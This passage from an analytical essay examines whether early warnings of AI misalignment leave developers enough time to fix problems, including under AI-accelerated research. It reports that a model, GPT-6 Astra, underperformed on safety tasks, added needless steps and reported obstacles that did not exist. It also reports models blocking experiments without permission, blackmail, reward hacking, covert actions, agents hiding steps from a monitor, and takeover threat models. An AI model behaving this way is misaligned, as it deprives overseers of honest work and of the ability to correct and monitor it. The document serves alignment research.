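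Available lead time, however, ends when a method fails, and according to the published evidence neither method has failed, so the last column gives only minimum values. For behavioural testing, 21 months is already long enough for four attempts on the worked example's schedule. A weakened method is still very useful during those months, because developers can combine it with others. But it is hard to know when the period has ended, because if a test had failed, the model might simply appear to behave very well.

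Two methods are also too few to support a general rule. If each method independently had only a 22% chance of giving a measurable sign before it weakened, both would still give one about 5% of the time. The two were not a random sample, because researchers had been watching both closely, and it would be hard to tell when a method weakened if it gave no sign.

The two cases are also not independent. Researchers found the early evaluation awareness by reading what models wrote, and the figures of 57.0% to 83.7% count only cases in which a model mentioned the test. That text has been a less complete record since September 2026, so awareness could rise further without changing those figures.

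## Does a fix made after an early warning hold in later models?

Anyone who responds to an early warning builds and tests a fix on a model weaker than the one that will reach the failure point, and relies on it still working several doublings later. If the fix stops working before then, the lead time has not helped them.

A fix may fail in situations unlike those in its training, or wear off as the developer trains the model further. A new model generation is a harder test, because a new pretraining run produces a base model without any of the old post-training, and the developer has to apply the same method again. Sceptics of iterative alignment doubt that methods developed on weak models will work on very capable ones. Supporters think developers can learn enough from weaker models to align stronger ones.

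### One try at superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fullest version of the sceptical argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He thinks humanity gets one try at building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, because a serious enough mistake would kill everyone. Developers can therefore test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. An AI that reasons well can work out whether a bid for power would succeed, so its behaviour while it is weak may be a poor guide to its behaviour later.

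Much of the essay is about engineers who prepared well and still failed. NASA had experience from earlier probes and an excellent understanding of the physics when it launched Mars Observer in 1992. The probe stopped communicating after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not have reproduced those months exactly.

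Yudkowsky also gives the example of the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Similarly, a fix for one fault in an AI model could make the model's reasoning harder to read, and so make the next fault harder for developers to detect.

Yudkowsky claims that people will not learn enough from weaker AIs, not that they will learn nothing. In *AGI Ruin*, his earlier list of difficulties, he says that human science could overcome all of them given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

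### Warnings that developers misread or hide

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a separate argument about warning signs in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence. Their example is the *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted sensors to warn of hull damage. In 2018 the company fired its director of marine operations after he told managers that monitoring was not enough, since the hull could fail within milliseconds. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

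OceanGate's instruments detected a precursor eleven months before the failure, but the company had no theory of carbon-fibre hulls with which to identify dangerous readings. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in the same position, because nobody can predict how a model's motives will change as it becomes more capable. If they are right, diagnosis could take longer than any lead time, and a developer that fixed only the visible symptom would have no reason to expect the fix to last.

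John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is about faults that training conceals. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and the programmers soon write software that fails without reporting an error. Wentworth thinks training on human ratings has the same effect, because it rewards a model for any fault that raters overlook. Such training fixes some problems in the short term but makes the rest harder to see.

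He accepts that large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and that humanity has survived this, but he answers that it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

Wentworth also describes faults that nobody thinks to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use. A laboratory test would not have revealed the harm, because even repeated testing finds only the failures that occur during the tests.

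### The case for learning from weaker models

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith agrees there may be a first critical try but questions how much follows from that. He ties the idea to the first point when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. After that point, people's safety depends on what the AIs choose to do.

Carlsmith notes that nobody can learn from an existential failure of any kind, and that this is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in settings that resemble the real one closely enough but where mistakes do less harm. In alignment they can also learn from smaller failures, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over and fails. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry is that weaker AIs may not resemble the dangerous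 ones closely enough, and he does not try to settle whether this is true.

He also thinks it may be possible to avoid some critical tries. If the rest of the world stays powerful enough, no AI will ever be able to take over alone. A takeover by several AIs is harder to rule out, whether they coordinate or each seek power at about the same time without coordinating. If two uncoordinated AIs misbehave six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second acts, but they would have little chance of doing that in a few days.

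Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety assumes that capabilities will improve approximately continuously as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, developers could test their methods as capabilities rise and correct the assumptions that turn out to be wrong. Progress could still be very fast, because the assumption relates capability to inputs, not to calendar time. Sam Bowman, who wrote Anthropic's essay on bumpers, relies on many different checks, so that if one misses a fault, another is likely to catch it, and no single method has to be right the first time.

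Yudkowsky answers both kinds of argument with the example of the German invasion of France in 1940. French commanders expected an army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to send troops. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but it was too fast for the French response. Continuity can therefore give a developer some lead time but not enough. Although France had many defences, he counts all its preparations as one try, because France could not start again when they failed.

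### What the two sides disagree about

The comments under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* narrow the gap between the two positions. One commenter lists replies by Carlsmith and others, including Paul Christiano, who expects experiments and trial and error to give a lot of feedback about what works. Another answers that the question was always whether people learn enough from weaker AIs, not whether they learn anything. A third concludes that the dispute is about how much of that learning transfers, and that people can't determine the amount from Yudkowsky's historical analogies. That seems right, because analogies can show that well-prepared people sometimes fail at a first attempt, but not how often a fix for one AI works on the next.

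How well a fix carries over to later models depends partly on whether a large gain in capability changes the kind of problem. If a stronger model is mostly a better version of a weaker one, a method that works on the weaker one has a good chance of working on the stronger one. If the stronger model can do something new, such as take over and keep its overseers from interfering, its circumstances differ from anything in the tests. Yudkowsky thinks this change will be much larger than the change a spacecraft faces in going from a test chamber to space. Carlsmith leaves the question open.

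Whether a fix holds also depends on whether failures stay visible. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, points out in a passage quoted in the comments that models may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in effect that this period has started to end, since a model that knows it is being tested may stop misbehaving where overseers can see it. They add that developers cannot tell how much of today's worrying behaviour is strategic and how much is the model playing a villainous AI, which makes any single warning easy to dismiss.

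Some people hold a position in between. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether developers could start with a fairly capable AI that mostly accepts correction and iterate carefully until it accepts correction in all circumstances. Its author takes the possibility seriously but thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

### Training models not to act covertly

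OpenAI and Apollo Research ran the best-known experiment on a fix for hidden misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains why scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing another aim, is harder to fix than other faults. Developers normally train a model until the unwanted outputs disappear. With scheming, the outputs may disappear because the model has stopped scheming or because it has learned to hide it better, and the two look the same from outside.

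The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert action and strategic deception, and tell the model to share its reasoning, report violations and refer unclear cases to people. The idea was that a model that learned the reasons behind the rules would apply them in new situations, whereas one that learned only which acts are penalized might become more careful to avoid being caught.

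To test this, researchers who had not built the training tasks used different methods to write 26 separate evaluations with more than 180 environments.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows show a reduction of about thirtyfold in new situations, which is good evidence that a fix can generalise, though rare but serious failures remained. In the last row, deception fell by only about half. OpenAI says that it measured this differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, and that it does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

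One possible reason is evaluation awareness, which rose during the training and makes covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, but evaluation awareness probably does not explain all of it. If the training had changed only evaluation awareness, and o3 always behaved well in tests it recognised, the trained version would have to recognise about 97% of tests to improve this much, even if the untrained version recognised none. In 2025, models mentioned being tested far less often than that, although they may sometimes have noticed without writing it down.

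The experiment shows that the fix carried over to new situations in the same two models, but not whether it would work on stronger ones. OpenAI's results also depend on researchers being able to read the models' reasoning and trust it. OpenAI said at the time that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and reason opaquely. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so repeating the experiment on a leading model and interpreting the result would now be more difficult.

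### The blackmail fix

Anthropic's work on blackmail tests more directly whether a method survives a change in what models can do, because the fault came from such a change. Anthropic now thinks the blackmail arose largely because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but not for models that act on their own with tools. The method stopped working on a new kind of model, as the sceptics would expect, but an audit revealed the failure and the company found a remedy within months, as supporters of iteration would expect.

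The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in scenarios very similar to the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They eventually got similar results from the chats about users' ethical dilemmas mentioned earlier, which contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples resembling the tests. But when they skipped the step in which a model revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was still 19%.

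Among the production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the near-copies and almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. The two models differed in other ways too, though the experiments also favor the broader training.

The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but Anthropic tested this on a small model, using only tasks meant to make models less harmful. The test therefore did not show whether the fix would survive heavy training for capability. Anthropic says it would not expect its methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it.

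The best evidence about later models is the perfect score of every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, a period of about seven months from October 2025 to May 2026. Anthropic applied its methods again to each new model and kept improving them, so the scores show that a fix can keep up if the developer keeps working on it, but not that the 2025 fix would still work unchanged. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the blackmail test. The researchers used older models in their experiments partly because those had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test. The company has seen no sign that its methods work less well on stronger models, but says that it has no systematic evidence on the question.

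Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for misbehaviour in newer models from six companies and found four further kinds in simulations: agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information. Several Claude models sometimes blocked or altered, without permission, an experiment they objected to, although they told the team. The search aimed to find failures, so it cannot show how common they are, but it does show that removing blackmail did not remove other misbehaviour.

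### Fixes for reward hacking

Experiments on reward hacking have produced smaller improvements. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a penalty that reduced the reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, whenever it was caught cheating during training. With larger penalties, its cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one coding benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another, neither of which it had trained on. The penalty also let the model keep improving at the real task. It works only where cheating can be detected during training, which gets harder as tasks become more complex.

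*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that cheating spreads from one kind to another more easily than the ability to detect it. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded flattery. Training it to flatter raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. The experimenters also trained a detector on one kind of cheating and tested it on another, using a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.75 to 0.77 between flattery and needlessly long answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the two was gaming code. Fixes also carried over better between flattery and long answers than between either of them and gaming code. Training against all three kinds at once worked almost as well on each as training against that kind alone, so a developer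 may do better to fix several related faults together.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that separate patches are not enough to stop reward hacking. One remedy it reviews is to keep updating whatever judges the model's work, because a model trained against a fixed judge will learn what that judge misses. On this view, no fix for reward hacking is final, and each more capable model needs a better judge.

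### How imperfect carry-over changes the lead time needed

If a fix visibly stops working, the developer can make another, but will need more attempts overall. Suppose that half of all attempts produce a working fix, as in the worked example, and that 60% of those fixes still work on the stronger model. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of lasting success. By the repeated-attempts formula, the developer needs seven attempts for 90% confidence instead of four. Made one after another, seven attempts take up to 32 months instead of 20, plus any time spent waiting for a stronger model to test the fixes on.

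Alternatively, the method may be sound but need rework for every generation, as with Anthropic's blackmail training or an updated judge. The rework then has to fit between one generation and the next. OpenAI has averaged one new base model about every four months, and each further attempt in the worked example takes four months, so the developer has no time to spare even if it notices the problem at once. If the rework takes only a month, because the diagnosis is still correct and most of the data is reusable, the developer can keep up by delaying the use of each new model by that month.

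A fix that stops working without anyone noticing is worse, because the developer ended work on the problem after the fix passed a check on the current model. The table uses the chances of a working fix from the worked example and an invented 20% chance that each doubling of the time horizon breaks the fix unnoticed.

| Doubling time | Available lead time | Chance of finding a working fix | Chance that it still works at the failure point |
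|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 94% | 69% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 75% | 65% |
| 89 days | about 9 months | 50% | 47% |

Increasing lead time from 12 to 21 months raises the chance of success by 19 percentage points without this assumption, but by only four with it, because a developer that finds a fix early relies on it through more doublings. Early warning is therefore much less useful if the developer does not keep testing the fix.

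Starting later, on a model closer to the failure point, would make the fix more likely to carry over but leave less time for a second attempt. A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by starting early and retesting the fix on every new model, using tests unlike those used in training. It can also measure carry-over directly by applying an old fix unchanged to a new generation and comparing the results. If a new generation arrives every four months, two such comparisons would take eight months, as long as the worked example allows for the whole first attempt.

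## What happens to lead time when AI speeds up AI research?

In the worked example so far, capabilities grow at a steady rate and people do the repairs. But developers increasingly use AI for both capability and alignment research. If AI speeds up capability research, models get from the precursor to the failure point sooner, and the available lead time shrinks. If AI also speeds up alignment research, the response time shrinks too. Whether the developer's chances improve depends on which shrinks more.

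### Comparing the two effects

AI is unlikely to speed up every step of a response. Let R be the response time without AI, f the share of it that AI can speed up, and s the factor by which AI speeds up that share. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before, so the new response time is:

R(1 − f + f/s)

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

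In the worked example, a response takes up to eight months. Diagnosing the problem and building a fix take four of those months, so f is 0.5. If AI does both four times as fast, they take one month, and the whole response takes five. If AI also doubles the pace of capability growth, the 12-month lead time falls to six months, and the margin between lead time and response time falls from four months to one.

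In this example, faster growth takes away six months of the developer's time, and faster repair saves only three. The first attempt ends at month 5, but a second would end at month 6.75, after the method has failed. The developer therefore has time for one attempt instead of two, which lowers its chance of a working fix from 75% to 50%.

The developer can fit in more attempts than before only if its response speeds up by a larger factor than capability growth does. In the example, the response became 1.6 times as fast, while growth became twice as fast. Even if AI did its half of the work instantly, the other half would still take four months, so better AI tools would not close this gap. The response can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when f is 0.5. If growth becomes more than twice as fast, the developer can keep up only by raising f, which means finding ways for AI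 to help with the other steps.

A developer could also slow capability research without slowing repairs by setting a waiting period on using new models for research and exempting safety work. The AI Futures Project would prefer such an exemption, but would give it up if it made the rule too complicated or too easy to get around.

### Steps that resist speeding up

The longest remaining step in the example is the wait for the next evaluation, which takes up to three of the five months and is under the developer's control. Monthly evaluations would leave time for another attempt, which they did not in the original example, because each further attempt now takes 1.75 months instead of four. With weekly evaluations, three attempts would fit into the six months, and the chance of a working fix would be 88%.

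Frequent testing helps only while the tests can still distinguish one model from the next. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic lowered its confidence in part of its August 2026 risk report because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. Faster progress makes tests saturate sooner, and realistic new ones already take longer to build.

Speeding up diagnosis and data preparation doesn't shorten the training run itself. Suppose the fix has to be in the data from the start of a seven-month pretraining run. If AI did the diagnosis and prepared the data four times as fast, the repaired model would be ready at month 12 at the earliest, instead of month 15. The lead time is now six months, so the fix would be much too late. Developers might respond to faster progress by choosing shorter runs. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, the longest sensible run, by Epoch's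 argument about run length, would be just under five months instead of 8.6. Even with a run that short, the repaired model would not be ready until about month 10.

Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. AI can write test scenarios and read the transcripts, but it can't shorten a trial in which people use a model for several weeks, and some faults appear only in extended use.

Human judgement may be the hardest step to speed up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear test of success, and that people find many of these hard to supervise. An automated research programme could therefore produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The paper sets aside sabotage by a misaligned AI, as well as research that finds no solution, because developers would at least know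 that such research had failed. A developer could save time by reviewing less of the work, but would then have less reason to believe the fix is sound.

### How much AI has sped up capability research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. The team compared how fast the scores grew before and after October 2025 and looked for the cause of any change.

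METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's central benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4.

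METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon contribute more.

The team listed reasons why the acceleration could be smaller or larger than it looks. It could be smaller because the benchmark index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It could be larger because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and because the index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

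Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the work. METR's own team disagreed somewhat, and the estimate of two is the view of most of its members.

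Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. The public version of its August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In September, according to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

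These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they may measure different things. METR compared the current pace with the pace before October 2025, while Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

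Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Under the speed-up formula, if AI made 44% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the whole would go only 1.7 times as fast. The polls may also be wrong. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

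The table applies METR's range to the worked example. Each margin is the lead time minus the response time.

| Pace of capability growth | Lead time | Margin if AI does not help with repairs | Margin if AI speeds up half the response 4 times | Margin if AI does that half instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 4 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 1.4 times | 8.6 months | 0.6 months | 3.6 months | 4.6 months |
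| 2 times | 6 months | 2 months short | 1 month | 2 months |
| 3 times | 4 months | 4 months short | 1 month short | None |

The row for 1.4 is probably the best guide to the industry as a whole, and the row for 2 is probably the best guide to Anthropic's own models. However, the 12-month lead time in the first row is based on a doubling time of four months. If the time horizon was already doubling every 89 days before the acceleration, the original lead time was about nine months. Doubling the pace would then leave 4.4 months, which is less than the five months needed to respond.

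METR also found that an early warning may have gone unrecognised. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, nearly four months later. If AI doubles the pace of research, a four-month delay covers as much progress as eight months did before.

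### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A one-time doubling of pace would halve the lead time, which would then stay constant. The lead time would keep shrinking if better AI kept speeding up the research that produces better AI. However, each improvement may be harder to find than the last, which would counteract this feedback. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of these effects in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR on whether the feedback could be strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

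The effect on lead time is easy to calculate if each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. In the worked example, the failure point is three doublings after the precursor, and the first doubling takes four months.

| Time each doubling takes, relative to the one before | Lead time for three doublings |
|---|---|
| 125% (progress gets harder) | 15.3 months |
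| 100% (steady growth) | 12 months |
| 80% | 9.8 months |
| 50% | 7 months |

A developer who knew only that the latest doubling took four months would plan for 12 months in every row. Faster repairs could make up some of the difference, but a repair can't take less time than the steps that AI cannot speed up.

Some steps in capability research are also hard to speed up, including training runs and experiments that need a lot of computing power. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

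The Institute for Progress (IFP) was more doubtful in August. It found limited evidence that partial automation was speeding up AI capabilities in general, and noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. METR's later finding weakens that objection, since the speed-up is clearest in unreleased models that Epoch could not test. But IFP also argued that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate, because data could run short or because skills that models learn on problems with checkable answers might not transfer to messier work.

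### AI as an alignment researcher

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much of the repair work AI can do. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, four agents surveyed the research literature, then five more worked in parallel to find a way to train the failure out of a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

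Each trial allowed about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Before running a trial, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method, and a monitoring model compared the paper with the code. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and disqualified any method that made the model noticeably less capable. The agents shared their results and kept running trials for up to 48 hours.

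For all ten failures, the best method improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Similarly, when Anthropic trained a model on near-copies of its blackmail test, behaviour elsewhere improved little.

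Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine them. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers received.

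The experiment covers only part of a response. People had already detected each failure, defined it and built benchmarks for it, and nobody had to deploy the result. The agents sped up the search for a fix, which takes three months in the worked example. If they cut that to two days, a speedup of about 45 times, the whole response would still take five months, the same as when AI did both diagnosis and building four times as fast.

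When agents try many fixes, more bad ones also get past the check. If a check wrongly passes one bad fix in ten, as in an earlier example, and an agent proposes 150 fixes, none of which work, about 15 will pass. Chen and colleagues also found agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. Some of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the monitor.

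Some evidence suggests that the approach works on larger models. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the checkpoint nearly matched the released model's scores on the ten failures. This is little evidence that the approach would work on other failures. A developer facing a new one, such as a model that recognises tests without writing that it has, may have no benchmark score for the agents to improve.

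### When the AI does worse on safety work

AI might also help less with alignment research than with capability research. OpenAI reported an example in November 2026, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary steps to safety tasks, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project to test models for sabotage was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

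OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist for the safety tasks and about 16% for the capability tasks. Telling Astra to be careful widened this gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

Astra does not seem to be underperforming in order to undermine alignment. Marcus Williams said publicly that there was no evidence the underperformance was strategic, and that the model may find such tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. Safety research often involves breaking into systems or training a model to evade monitors, which resembles work that safety training teaches models to refuse. The gap mostly remained after OpenAI excluded runs in which Astra refused or wrote that it had decided to hold back. It shrank substantially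 only when OpenAI also removed every run whose reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt.

Underperformance would harm a repair to a similar degree whatever the motive. As a crude illustration, suppose that AI speeds up capability work four times but safety work only 2.5 times, or 10/16 as much. The response in the worked example would then take 5.6 months instead of five, and with a six-month lead time the margin would fall from a month to less than two weeks. Most of the sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, so the developer might not know that its repairs were running late.

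OpenAI can use GPT-5.6 Sol for the affected tasks, though it is a less capable model. This is a reasonable stopgap while only one model has the problem.

### How long a fast period might last

The AI Futures Project's illustration puts 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. That is enough for two eight-month responses in sequence, or three five-month ones. But if progress accelerates throughout, most of that time comes at the beginning. Suppose there are six equal steps in capability, each taking 70% as long as the one before. The first takes about six months and the last about one. A developer has more than 13 months to respond if the precursor appears at the start and the method fails three steps later, but less than five if the precursor appears halfway through and the method fails at the end.

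The AI Futures Project argues that a rule limiting capability research to a fixed share of compute adds most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels. The group thinks extra time is worth much more later, when the risk of moving too fast is higher and more capable AIs can help with alignment.

The 1.5-year period is only an illustration, and forecasters disagree even about when it would start. thezvi cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive in 2028. In a simple METR forecast cited by IFP, AI automates over 99% of research tasks by 2032. These dates span five years, more than three times the length of the period.

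Many people shortened their forecasts after METR's November report. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion (very rapid AI-driven progress) in 2027, and Christiano sees a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. thezvi thinks people have changed their minds too much, and advises preparing for both a chaotic 2027 and a 2029 that still looks mostly normal. Part of the shift is people catching up with METR's estimate. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, at or below the bottom of METR's range.
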